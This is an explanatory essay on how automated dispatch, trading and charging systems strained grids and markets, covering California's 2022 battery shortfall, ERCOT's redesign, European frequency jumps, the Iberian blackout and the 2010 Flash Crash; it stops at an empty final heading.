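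Batteries that provide regulation or reserves must keep enough energy to do so. On 6 September, some had so little charge left that they had to recharge to meet this requirement. Recharging one battery while others are discharging into the same grid mostly moves energy between them, and some of it is lost.

A software fault made it harder to fill the batteries by blocking them from bidding more than $150 per MWh to charge. When power cost more than that, a battery could not buy it, even if the evening price would have repaid the owner several times over. CAISO's staff got around the fault by ordering batteries to charge.

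A rule against abuse of market power may also have contributed. When transmission limits leave an area with few competing suppliers, CAISO's software can replace high offers with lower default ones. This usually protects customers when the supplier is a gas plant, but it can hurt them when it is a battery. Bushnell and colleagues give the example of a battery that the rule forces to sell at $200 per MWh at 2 p.m., in place of a gas plant offering $225. Customers save $25 per MWh, but if the battery is then empty in the evening, the price may depend on customers who agree to cut their use for $950 or $1,900.

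The two groups of overseers interpret the evidence on this rule differently. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring found that it very rarely changed how much batteries produced in 2022. Bushnell and colleagues estimate from the department's data that the effect averaged about 10 MW in the third quarter, but they object to averaging over all of the quarter's roughly 2,000 hours. If the effect was confined to six afternoon hours on each of the ten tightest days, it would have been more than 350 MW in each of those hours.

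### What nobody has explained

Bushnell and colleagues could not establish why the program dispatched batteries so heavily from 1:30 p.m. The drop in transfers is part of the reason. According to CAISO, imports usually rise as solar output falls, but that afternoon they fell.

The near-zero output at 5 p.m. is also puzzling. Orders from CAISO's staff account for only about 350 MW of the decline, and the minimum charge rule was holding back only one or two batteries before 5. Some batteries may have been empty, and others may have been recharging to meet their reserve duties.

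The largest unknown is whether other plants could have met demand at 2 p.m. If so, using the batteries then was a mistake, but if not, holding them back would have moved the shortage from the evening to the afternoon. Bloomberg reported at the time that there was still plenty of solar and other supply in mid-afternoon, but Bushnell and colleagues are less sure. Low prices in the Southwest suggest that spare power existed, though transmission limits may have kept it out of California. Public data also do not show how much of the unused gas and hydropower was located where it could have helped.

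### Minimum charge rules

In 2021 CAISO introduced a rule meant to prevent this, which set a minimum state of charge for batteries that utilities rely on to meet their capacity obligations. The rule took effect on days when the day-ahead market showed a shortfall. Staff chose the critical hours, which were 6 to 9 p.m. on 6 September, and the software calculated how much energy each battery needed to hold at each hour to get through them.

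The minimum-charge rule was active on 6 September, but the batteries still discharged early. In most hours of the heat wave, the minimum was lower than the charge the batteries already held, so it had no effect. On 6 September it rose sharply only just before the critical period. A requirement for 6 p.m. also cannot affect a five-minute dispatch program until 6 p.m. falls within the program's window. Alderete shows a battery whose dispatch changed when a higher minimum first entered that window. By the time the program takes the requirement into account, a battery might already have discharged, and it could then meet the minimum only by buying power at emergency prices.

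Owners have a version of this tool. They can specify how much charge a battery should have at the end of each hour, but they rarely use it, and an example from Bushnell and colleagues shows why. A battery holds 325 MWh, and its owner expects to add 50 MWh of cheap solar power within the hour. To avoid selling too much, the owner sets a minimum of 360 MWh. Prices turn out to be high, and the battery buys only 20 MWh. It then has to buy another 15 MWh to reach the minimum, whatever the price.

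A minimum charge level that holds energy back can itself cause a shortage. On 16 August 2023, five-minute prices in California rose above $700 per MWh between about 3:45 and 4:55 p.m., and reached the $1,000 cap in some intervals. At around the same time, the number of batteries at their minimum charge jumped from one or two to about 20, which took roughly 2,000 MW off the market. Unlike a battery with a high offer, a battery at its minimum stays unavailable however high the price gets.

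CAISO never explained the spike, so Bushnell and colleagues treat the minimum as a possible cause. If the minimum did cause it, the rule also hurt the owners of the batteries it restricted. Fifteen-minute prices had mostly stayed below $300, so an owner could have sold energy at that price and then had to buy it back for as much as $1,000 when the minimum prevented delivery.

A second price spike that evening may have had a similar cause. CAISO's staff raised the demand figure in the fifteen-minute market by more than 4,000 MW, and prices there reached $2,000 for most of the hour after 6 p.m. Five-minute prices for the same hour were between about $75 and $128. Bushnell and colleagues consider the adjustment much too large, though they speculate that the staff may have been trying to save battery charge by bringing in more imports or starting more plants.

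### Orders from the control room

CAISO's staff can also override the dispatch program and set a battery's schedule themselves. They did so throughout the heat wave, and about 64% of the schedules they set were for zero output, meaning the battery should hold its charge. At the time, owners received nothing for the sales they missed as a result.

On 6 September these orders came late and may have made matters worse for some batteries. Bushnell and colleagues interpret the data on minimum charges that day, published by the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring, as evidence of a chain reaction. When staff held back one battery, the program still had to get the same amount of power, so it took more from others, and staff then had to hold those back too. Each order worked as intended for the battery that received it, but the fleet as a whole kept draining.

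Avoiding this means managing the fleet's energy as a whole, which gets harder as the fleet grows. Bushnell and colleagues think manual orders can work for one or two very large plants, but are far more difficult for a hundred or more batteries and hydropower plants whose limits need adjusting every few minutes. Holding back too few batteries lets the rest run down, while holding back too many leaves too little capacity to follow demand, as may have happened in August 2023.

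In late July 2023, CAISO's staff relied on the market rather than manual orders to keep batteries charged, and supply sometimes fell short, apparently in part because batteries were low. Software bugs that CAISO had not yet found also contributed, so those days are poor evidence for either approach.

### Putting the evening's value into the offer

Higher offers can preserve a battery's stored energy while keeping it available. In May 2024 CAISO proposed letting batteries offer above $1,000 on days when prices elsewhere in the West suggested that power would be worth more than that. The limit would be CAISO's fourth-highest estimated hourly price for the day, up to $2,000.

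The choice of the fourth-highest price follows from the size of a typical battery. With four hours of energy, an owner would like to sell in the four most expensive hours. Selling an hour's worth of energy early means missing the cheapest of those four, so the fourth-highest price is what the early sale costs. CAISO's default offers in the real-time market use the same idea:

default offer = 1.1 × the larger of (charging cost + wear) and (Nth-highest day-ahead price)

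N is the number of hours the battery can run at full output, and the charging cost allows for energy lost in storage. The formula estimates the continuation value, but it is correct only for a full battery. Suppose the four highest day-ahead prices are $1,000, $900, $700 and $500. A full four-hour battery gives up $500 by selling an hour's worth of energy early, and its default offer is $550. If the battery has only two hours of energy left, it gives up $900, but its default offer is still $550. It would sell at $600 in the afternoon and miss the higher evening price. Day-ahead prices also reflect the previous day's expectations, so the formula's estimate is too low on days that turn out worse than forecast.

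Bushnell and colleagues supported the 2024 proposal but expected only modest benefits. Under CAISO's estimates, the limit on battery offers on 6 September 2022 would have been $2,000 per MWh, high enough to fix one problem with the old $1,000 cap. In an emergency, CAISO can pay some large customers up to about $1,900 per MWh to cut their use, partly to conserve battery charge. Under the old cap, the dispatch program would drain the batteries first because they looked cheaper.

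The proposal kept the 75-minute delay. It also does not help when only batteries and other plants with limited energy remain, because raising one battery's offer then only changes which battery runs out first. A higher cap can also raise afternoon prices, although Bushnell and colleagues expected lower prices in the tightest hours to offset this, because more energy would remain for those hours.

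In December 2021 CAISO proposed letting battery owners make offers that depend on the battery's state of charge. An owner with four hours of energy could ask $400 for the first hour's worth, $600 for the second, $800 for the third and $1,000 for the last. If the afternoon price jumped to $500, the battery would sell for an hour and then stop, without a new offer or a call from the control room. CAISO dropped the proposal in July 2022, less than two months before the heat wave. Bushnell and colleagues believe the proposal would have kept batteries from draining before their owners could respond.

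### California's larger fleet

CAISO let the minimum charge rule expire in September 2023. Its staff can now order a battery to hold a set amount of energy until a given time, and the payment accounts for the sales the owner misses. In 2022 such orders were unpaid. Since November 2023 the software has also used past experience to estimate how much charge batteries will use providing regulation, which it did not count in 2022.

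In its *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025), CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring still gives the look-ahead window as 65 minutes for the five-minute market, and warns that high prices early in the day can leave batteries short of charge for the evening. The department also found that some of the battery capacity that utilities count on was unavailable when supply was tight for several hours in a row.

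Looking ahead can also cause the opposite error. The program may schedule a battery to charge at a higher price than the owner bid, because forecast prices later in the window are high enough to sell the energy at a profit. If those prices fall before the battery can sell, the owner has bought expensive energy and doesn't make the expected profit.

By December 2024 CAISO had about 13,000 MW of batteries that could store 47,300 MWh, around three times as much as in September 2022. They supplied 8.6% of the area's energy between 4 and 9 p.m. in 2024, compared with 2.4% during the heat wave. A larger fleet makes an evening shortage less likely, but it also makes a shared mistake more harmful. In 2022 the fleet was short by about a sixth of its capacity, which for the 2024 fleet would be almost 8,000 MWh.

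### The Texas redesign

Texas changed a different part of the calculation on 5 December 2025, when its grid operator, ERCOT, began to set energy and reserves together every five minutes and to account for how much energy each battery has available (ERCOT, 2025). *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (Drake, 2026) explains that ERCOT had previously fixed most reserve duties the day before and modeled each battery as two machines, a generator and a customer. ERCOT now models each battery as one machine and decides in each interval whether its capacity is worth more as energy or as reserve.

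This can protect stored energy indirectly. Suppose a battery's offer is $300 and the energy price is $500. Selling 1 MWh then gains $200. If the price for holding the same capacity in reserve is $250, the battery earns more by keeping its energy. But the reserve price reflects how scarce reserves are at that moment. On an afternoon with plenty of reserves it might be $5, and the battery would sell, even if supply was going to be desperately short that evening. Drake describes a comparison between two uses of a battery in the same five minutes. Weighing the afternoon against the evening still depends on the owner's offer.

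The early results are more about efficiency than stored energy. Fewer transmission limits have constrained the market, and batteries now provide a larger share of one type of reserve and a slightly smaller share of another, which has shifted to plants that can run for longer. ERCOT also ordered far fewer plants to switch on for reliability in December than in November (ERCOT, 2026). *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (2026), from the data firm Grid Status, describes a smooth start until Winter Storm Fern in January. *6 Months in Review* (Sheldon, 2026), a blog post from the data company Yes Energy, concludes that prices suggest the design is working as intended, though the half-year it covers ended before the hottest part of the Texas summer.

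By March 2026 Texas had 18,795 MW of storage, more than California had at the end of 2024. One question Drake lists as unsettled is how long a battery must be able to run to qualify for each type of reserve. If the requirement is short, a battery with little charge can count as reserve even though it may run out before the emergency ends. Lengthening the requirement keeps more energy in the batteries but leaves less to sell.

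## Power swings when many machines act at the same moment

California's batteries caused trouble by running out of energy. Machines can also disturb a grid without running out of energy, if enough of them change their output at the same moment. This happens on the European grid every day at predictable times.

Europe's grid carries alternating current at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles per second. Large generators spin in step with the current. When demand exceeds supply, the energy of their rotation makes up the shortfall, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises. The frequency is nearly the same across the continental grid, so a mismatch in one country affects all the others within seconds. Large deviations can damage generators, and automatic systems start disconnecting customers if the frequency falls too far.

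### A step against a slope

Until October 2025, Europe's day-ahead market traded power mainly in one-hour blocks. Demand changes smoothly, but many plants change their output abruptly at the start of each block.

Suppose demand rises steadily by 4,000 MW per hour from 6 to 8 a.m., and plants sell exactly the average demand for each hour. A mismatch of about 27,000 MW moves the frequency by 1 Hz, according to *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. The table shows demand and supply relative to demand at 6 a.m.

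| Time | Demand (MW) | Supply (MW) | Mismatch (MW) | Frequency (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30 | +2,000 | +2,000 | 0 | 50.000 |
| Just before 7:00 | +4,000 | +2,000 | −2,000 | 49.926 |
| Just after 7:00 | +4,000 | +6,000 | +2,000 | 50.074 |
| 7:30 | +6,000 | +6,000 | 0 | 50.000 |

At 7 a.m. the grid frequency jumps by 0.148 hertz. Supply still equals demand over each full hour, because the surplus in the first half cancels the shortage in the second.

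More generally, the deviation on each side of the jump is

deviation = r T / (2K)

where r is how fast demand changes, T is the length of a block and K is 27,000 MW per Hz. In the evening, when demand falls, plants step down and the frequency drops instead. Reserves respond to the real jumps and pull the frequency back, usually within 15 to 20 minutes. Engineers call these jumps deterministic frequency deviations, because their timing and direction are predictable.

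Power plant owners have a good reason to change output abruptly on the hour. Suppose a hydropower plant has sold 100 MW for one hour and 300 MW for the next. If it raises output steadily from ten minutes before the hour to ten minutes after, it delivers about 8 MWh too much in the first hour and 8 MWh too little in the second, and the owner has to settle both differences. If it jumps to 300 MW exactly on the hour, there is nothing to settle. ENTSO-E reports that requiring companies to balance over a whole settlement period leads them to change output as late and as fast as they can.

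A longer look-ahead window would not fix these power swings. An owner who knows the whole day's schedule may still do best by changing output abruptly on the hour, because settlement depends on the total energy delivered in each block, regardless of when in the block it arrives. The owner does not account for the harm to everyone else on the grid.

Total output can jump even when it is supposed to stay the same. If a hydropower plant takes over from a coal plant at 9 p.m., the hydropower plant reaches its new output almost at once. The coal plant's ramp limit makes it reduce its output slowly, so the grid has too much power for several minutes.

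### How large a jump the grid can tolerate

The continental grid keeps 3,000 MW of fast reserve, enough to cover the loss of two large power plants at once. Losing 3,000 MW lowers the frequency by about 110 mHz, but ENTSO-E allows for a drop of 125 mHz because the grid sometimes responds less strongly. Even then, it wants the frequency to stay above 49.8 Hz, which is 200 mHz below normal. That leaves 75 mHz for frequency jumps at block edges.

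In its 2019 report, ENTSO-E found that the jumps often exceeded this limit. About 85% of deviations above 75 mHz over the previous two years were deterministic, as were more than 90% of those above 100 mHz. In the winter months of 2018 and 2019, jumps of more than 100 mHz occurred daily. The largest upward jump reached 173 mHz, at 6 a.m. on 24 January 2019.

During such a jump, part of the fast reserve is already in use. If two large plants failed at that moment, the remaining reserve might be too small to keep the frequency above 49.8 Hz. ENTSO-E could ask for more reserve, but considers this expensive and says it would not remove the cause. The slower automatic reserves start only after an imbalance appears, which is too late for a jump this fast.

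### The evening of 10 January 2019

The danger became clear when a jump coincided with an unrelated fault. At 1:25 p.m. on 9 January 2019, a communication line between two substations on the border of Germany and Austria failed. A German control system kept using the last readings from four power lines, which showed Germany exporting 723 MW. Wind output in Germany then fell from 34,000 MW to 4,000 MW, and the actual flow reversed to an import of up to 330 MW. The control system still counted the old exports, so it calculated a surplus of up to about 1,000 MW in its area and reduced generation to remove it.

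The result was a real shortage that looked like balance to the German operators. They checked the readings twice on 10 January without finding the fault. The first check compared two copies of the same frozen value, and the second used correct readings from other meters that the faulty controller did not use. By 9 p.m. the frequency had been low for more than a day, and ENTSO-E puts the dip at that point at about 60 mHz. (By its own rule, an error of 1,000 MW explains a little under 40 mHz.)

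When the trading blocks changed at 9 p.m., France's scheduled exchange with its neighbors shifted by 3,300 MW and Switzerland's by 2,400 MW. Two minutes later the frequency fell to 49.808 Hz, the largest deviation on the continental grid since 2006. A French emergency scheme then automatically disconnected industrial customers who had agreed to this in advance, cutting demand by 1,250 MW within five seconds and about 1,700 MW within 30. The frequency recovered within minutes.

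Without the fault, a jump of the same size would have left the frequency near 49.87 Hz. ENTSO-E explains in a separate report that a lasting dip like the one on 10 January is dangerous mainly when combined with another event, such as a large plant failure or a jump at a block edge. On 10 January almost all the fast reserve was in use, so the grid could not have absorbed another large failure without cutting off more customers.

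The control center responsible for Serbia, North Macedonia and Montenegro helped by departing from its schedule. It was due to switch off a 300 MW hydropower unit, but its staff saw that the frequency was low and kept the unit running. They needed only a reading of the grid's current state and permission to act on it, not a forecast.

### Shorter trading blocks

Europe's day-ahead market switched to 15-minute blocks for power delivered from 1 October 2025. By the formula above, quartering the length of a block should also quarter the size of each jump. In the example, the deviation on each side of a block edge falls from 74 to 19 mHz, though there are four times as many edges.

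*Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the last three months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. It also splits each hour's frequency curve into waves that repeat once, twice or four times an hour. The last three rows of the table give the wave height exceeded in only one hour in ten, calculated from the squared values in the paper.

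| October to December | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time at least 75 mHz above 50 Hz | 2.23 hours | 0.61 hours |
| Time at least 75 mHz below 50 Hz | 3.49 hours | 1.70 hours |
| Hours with a deviation above 75 mHz | 458 | 288 |
| Hours with a deviation above 100 mHz | 62 | 39 |
| Hourly wave | 18.7 mHz | 13.6 mHz |
| Half-hourly wave | 17.6 mHz | 13.4 mHz |
| Quarter-hourly wave | 18.9 mHz | 21.6 mHz |

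The deviations partly moved to the quarter-hours, but they also became smaller overall. The time that the frequency spent at least 75 mHz from normal fell by 60%, to the lowest for those months in any year with usable data since 2015.

Three months is a short period, and the figures vary widely from year to year. Böttcher and colleagues note a similar fall between 2017 and 2018, without this reform. But from July to September 2025, just before the change, the grid spent almost eight hours outside the limit, which was high for the season. A general improvement in the grid would probably have shown up in those months too, so the reform is the most likely explanation.

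The improvement was smaller than the simple formula predicts, partly because Germany already had some quarter-hourly trading before the reform. Also, coal and gas plants are expensive to start for a short run, so their owners often offer several 15-minute blocks as a package, and many of these packages still begin and end on the hour. The largest remaining dip comes at 10 p.m., and Böttcher and colleagues suspect that it has little to do with trading. Germany has stricter noise limits from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. These limits are reasonable locally, but many wind turbines may slow down or stop at the same time to comply, which together removes a noticeable amount of power from the grid.

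Even shorter blocks would shrink the steps further. Five-minute blocks would reduce the deviation in the example to about 6 mHz, but companies would have to manage three times as many blocks. ENTSO-E's 2019 list of possible remedies also includes schedules that slope from one block to the next, which could remove the steps whatever the block length.

### Car chargers that wait a random time

Electric car chargers can produce the same kind of step on the demand side. Suppose 300,000 cars are plugged in and their chargers are set to start at midnight, when a cheap overnight tariff begins. Each charger is safe locally and draws 7 kilowatts, but together they raise demand by 2,100 MW almost instantly.

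Britain addresses this with a random delay. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require home and workplace chargers to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second. Chargers must also be able to wait for up to 1,800 seconds, and it must be possible to change the maximum remotely. Some of them are exempt, as described below. The reason for the delay, according to BSI's *Smart EV charging regulations requirements*, is to keep the grid stable when many chargers operate at the same time. (BSI is Britain's national standards body.)

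The same regulations make the problem more likely in one respect. Chargers come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks (8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m.), which owners can override. This moves demand out of the evening peak, but if many chargers have defaults that start at 10 p.m., it also gives those chargers a common starting time.

If each charger waits a random time of up to ten minutes, an average of 500 of the 300,000 chargers start each second. That number typically varies by only about 22, because so many chargers choose their delays independently. Demand therefore rises by about 3.5 MW per second, or 210 MW per minute, which other plants can follow much more easily than an instant jump of 2,100 MW. Extending the maximum delay to 30 minutes would slow the rise to 70 MW per minute.

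Better forecasts alone would not spread out the chargers' start times. If every charger ran the same program, predicted the midnight jump perfectly and waited until 12:05 to avoid it, the jump would move to 12:05. Identical machines need something that makes them behave differently. A central operator could assign each charger its own start time, but a random delay works nearly as well and requires no communication or count of the other chargers.

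The average wait is only five minutes, which matters little to an owner if the cheap tariff lasts for several hours. But an owner who waits voluntarily gains almost nothing, because a single charger has no noticeable effect on the grid. The benefit appears only when most chargers wait, which is a good reason to require the delay by law rather than leave it to owners.

The delay slows the rise in demand but does not reduce the final level, so after ten minutes the chargers in the example still draw 2,100 MW. If that is more than the local cables or available power plants can handle, the chargers have to spread their demand over hours instead of minutes.

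Some chargers are exempt from the delay. Companies can pay owners for permission to pause or shift charging when the grid needs it, and chargers providing this service start or stop immediately, according to *Smart charge point regulations explained*, by the charger manufacturer myenergi. This makes sense in an emergency, when a ten-minute wait could be too long. But if one company switches thousands of exempt chargers together, it can cause the same jump in demand unless its own software staggers them.

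No one appears to have published a measurement of how much the delay has smoothed British demand. The case for the delay rests on simple arithmetic, which is fairly robust because it requires only that chargers choose their delays independently.

Power plants could also stagger their changes in output. In the earlier example, supply steps up by 4,000 MW at 7 a.m. If many small plants spread their steps evenly between 6:30 and 7:30 instead, total supply would rise in an almost straight line and match demand throughout. But a plant that made a 100 MW step 15 minutes late would deliver 25 MWh less than it had sold for that hour, and its owner would have to settle the difference even though the delay had helped balance the grid. A rule that applies to each plant and each block separately therefore discourages the staggering that would remove the jump.

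### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Rapid changes in output also played a part in the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators found no single cause in its final report, published in March 2026. The collapse began with high voltage rather than a jump in frequency.

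Operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering net energy. A plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Many renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. If such a plant absorbs 20 units at 100 MW, it absorbs only 10 at 50 MW. Cutting its output therefore raises the voltage, even if the voltage is already too high.

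In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid oscillated twice. Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and connecting more lines, which also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. They had disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage, because the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and they had to reconnect them manually. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to the panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The operators' actions had left the grid less able to cope with the next problem.

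*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) recounts the panel's finding that large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48. These plants kept their reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less of it, which raised the voltage further. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more in several provinces over the next two seconds. Disconnecting protects a plant's equipment, but each disconnection removed reactive power absorption and raised the voltage for the remaining plants. By 12:33:21, the lines to France had also disconnected.

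This cascade is a clear case of local protection causing system-level harm, although many of the plants were not locally safe by the standards that applied to them. The panel found that many plants had protection settings that did not meet the requirements, and some disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated. But even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its grid to run at voltages close to the level at which plants could disconnect.

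It is much less certain that prices caused the 500 MW reduction. The panel's briefing explains that fast changes in the output targets of plants with fixed proportions cause fast changes in voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the official summary, lists "rapid output reductions" among many interacting factors. Neither document attributes these reductions to prices. Power Magazine's account of the full report lists schedule changes, market signals and protective disconnections as reasons a plant's output may drop. It also includes schedule changes that drive fast ramps among the weaknesses that combined that day.

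Day-ahead prices fell that morning as renewable output grew, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, but this does not explain what happened at 12:32. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, notes that schedule changes at the top of the hour have contributed to oscillations in the past. However, the panel traced the first oscillation that afternoon to unstable power electronics in southern Spain and did not consider either oscillation a direct cause of the blackout.

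Missing records also limit what anyone can conclude. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why some generators disconnected before the blackout, because their owners had no recordings of the fault. In the last minute before the cascade, about 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants disconnected or quickly reduced their output for unknown reasons. The evidence supports the claim that rapid drops in output helped raise the voltage, and that market schedules can produce such drops, but it does not establish that a price change set off the blackout.

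The panel recommends that plants adjust their reactive power to the actual voltage wherever possible, and that connection rules or control settings smooth out rapid changes in output. A plant that follows both recommendations would disturb the voltage less, whether its owner was responding to a price, a schedule or something else.

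## The stock market Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can disturb each other more directly than power plants or car chargers can, because they react to each other's trades. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the price of the leading futures contract on US stocks fell by 5% in about five minutes and recovered within half an hour. No news explained either move. Rooney reports in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* that about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared. Staff of the two main US market regulators, the SEC for stocks and the CFTC for futures, published a joint report that September, and researchers have argued about the cause ever since.

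### The traders and their rules

The crash began in the E-mini S&P 500 future, a contract that gains or loses $50 for each point the S&P 500 stock index moves. With the index at about 1,113, one contract gave its buyer the gains and losses on roughly $56,000 of stock. Traders send orders to an electronic order book, where offers to buy wait below the current price and offers to sell wait above it. A large sale fills the highest-priced buy orders first, then lower ones, so the price falls until new buyers arrive. The waiting buy orders are a carried-over state, because each sale leaves fewer of them for the next seller.

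At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the stocks it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but news reports identified it as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. Such a rule can work well on an ordinary day, when heavy trading usually means there are many buyers.

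High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first to buy. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, identifies 16 such accounts, which did about a third of all E-mini trading on the three days before the crash. These traders aim to hold very little. An earlier version of the paper, from 2014, estimates that as a group they got rid of half of any holding in about 140 seconds. Almost 200 slower accounts, which the paper calls market makers, also bought and resold during the day without building up large positions.

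Cross-market arbitrageurs looked for gaps between the price of the E-mini and the prices of the stocks in the index. When the E-mini was cheaper, they bought it and sold either the stocks or SPY, a fund that holds them. This made them important buyers of the E-mini, but it also passed the selling on to the stock market.

### How trading volume sped up the sales

If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts among themselves and raise volume to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no additional long-term buyer has appeared. That is close to the program's actual rate. It sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 and a half minutes, an average of 2,600 a minute.

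A simple model shows when this feedback gets out of hand. Let B be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, and let m be the number of times that each contract the program sells changes hands, counting the first sale. Volume in minute t is then

V(t) = B + 0.09 m V(t − 1)

If 0.09 m is less than 1, volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09 m). The table uses a B of 10,000.

| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
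|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 5 | 18,200 | 1,640 |
| 9 | 52,600 | 4,740 |
| 12 | keeps growing | keep growing |

If m is above about 11, the sales accelerate until the program runs out of contracts or trading stops. Kirilenko and colleagues put the increase in volume during the crash at 14 times the size of the fund's sale. Other sellers caused part of that increase, so m was probably lower than 14, but the figure suggests that the market may have been close to that threshold of 11.

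### The afternoon, minute by minute

The times and amounts below come from the regulators' report, as summarized in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues. (FOW is a trade publication for the futures industry.)

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 p.m. | Fears of a European debt default have pushed the Dow down 2.5%. Waiting buy orders for the E-mini have shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. |
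| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls another 1.7%. Waiting buy orders drop to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise. |
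| 2:51 | The fund's program stops. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the drop. |

In the last 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. About 55,000 contracts changed hands in those seconds, so the fund's 9% rule required it to sell about 5,000 more, even though the trading had mostly moved contracts from one short-term holder to another.

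The pause came from a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades. The safeguard stops trading when a chain of orders is about to move the price by more than a set amount, which for the E-mini was six index points, or a little over half a percent. Traders can still submit, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then sets a single price at which trading resumes.

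The fund's program still had 40,000 contracts to sell after the pause. It sold them in about five and a half minutes, almost three times as fast as before, and the price rose anyway. The speed of the selling therefore cannot fully explain the crash, which also depended on how many traders were willing to buy.

A second crisis began in individual stocks at about 2:45 p.m. Many trading firms' programs shut down automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms offered worse prices, and others stopped buying altogether. Any one firm could withdraw without much effect on the market, but so many withdrew together that some stocks had almost no buyers left.

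Orders to sell then met "stub quotes", absurd prices that some market makers had posted only to meet their duty to always quote a price. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), shares of Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds were at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Exchanges canceled these trades but let many others at bad prices stand. Some of the sellers were small investors who had left standing orders to sell if a stock fell below a certain price.

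### What the account records show

Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential CFTC records that, unlike public data, identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade. The records covered more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. The researchers used the first three days to classify accounts as intermediaries. An account qualified if it traded at least 10 contracts on one of those days, usually ended the day holding no more than 5% of what it had traded, and kept its holdings close to their end-of-day level throughout the day. The researchers labeled the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders. Because the labels did not depend on what an account did on 6 May, the researchers could test whether its behavior changed that day.

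They related the group's holdings, y, to the price, p, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φ Δy(t − 1) + δ y(t − 1) + Σᵢ βᵢ Δp(t − i) + ε(t)

Here Δ means the change over one second, i runs from 0 to 20 seconds, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient δ measures how fast the group gets rid of what it holds, and each βᵢ measures how it trades after a price change i seconds earlier. Kirilenko and colleagues let every coefficient take a different value while prices were crashing. For high-frequency traders, only one of the 21 price coefficients changed by a statistically significant amount. A joint test found no significant change overall for this group, but the slower market makers did change their pattern.

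A firm that had tested its high-frequency program on 5 May would have had little warning of what the program would take part in on 6 May, because the program behaved about the same on both days while the orders around it were different. This evidence applies to the 16 accounts as a group, so one or two could have behaved unusually without showing up in the result.

The records also show that the intermediaries could absorb little of the selling. The combined net holdings of the high-frequency traders and market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. According to the earlier version of the paper, long-term sellers sold a net total of about 84,000 contracts during the fall, while long-term buyers bought a net total of about 50,000. A mixed group that the researchers call opportunistic traders took about 31,000 of the remaining 34,000. Many of them were probably arbitrageurs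 selling stocks at the same time.

In the published paper, Kirilenko and colleagues draw no conclusion about cause from the link between holdings and prices. In the earlier version, they conclude that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. In their example, buy orders for only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00. A fast program sells 100 contracts to those buyers and immediately offers to buy 100 at the next price down, 999.75. If the selling continues, it buys the contracts back a quarter of a point cheaper and makes $1,250. This speeds up a price move by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but helps to deplete the order book in a crash.

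The records fit this account. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders made 34% of the sales that filled a waiting buy order, but 55% of the last 100 before the price dropped. On 6 May the shares were 26% and 39%. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that the practice makes it costlier for slower market makers to stay in the market. They could not measure that cost, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results came out.

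### Disputes over the cause

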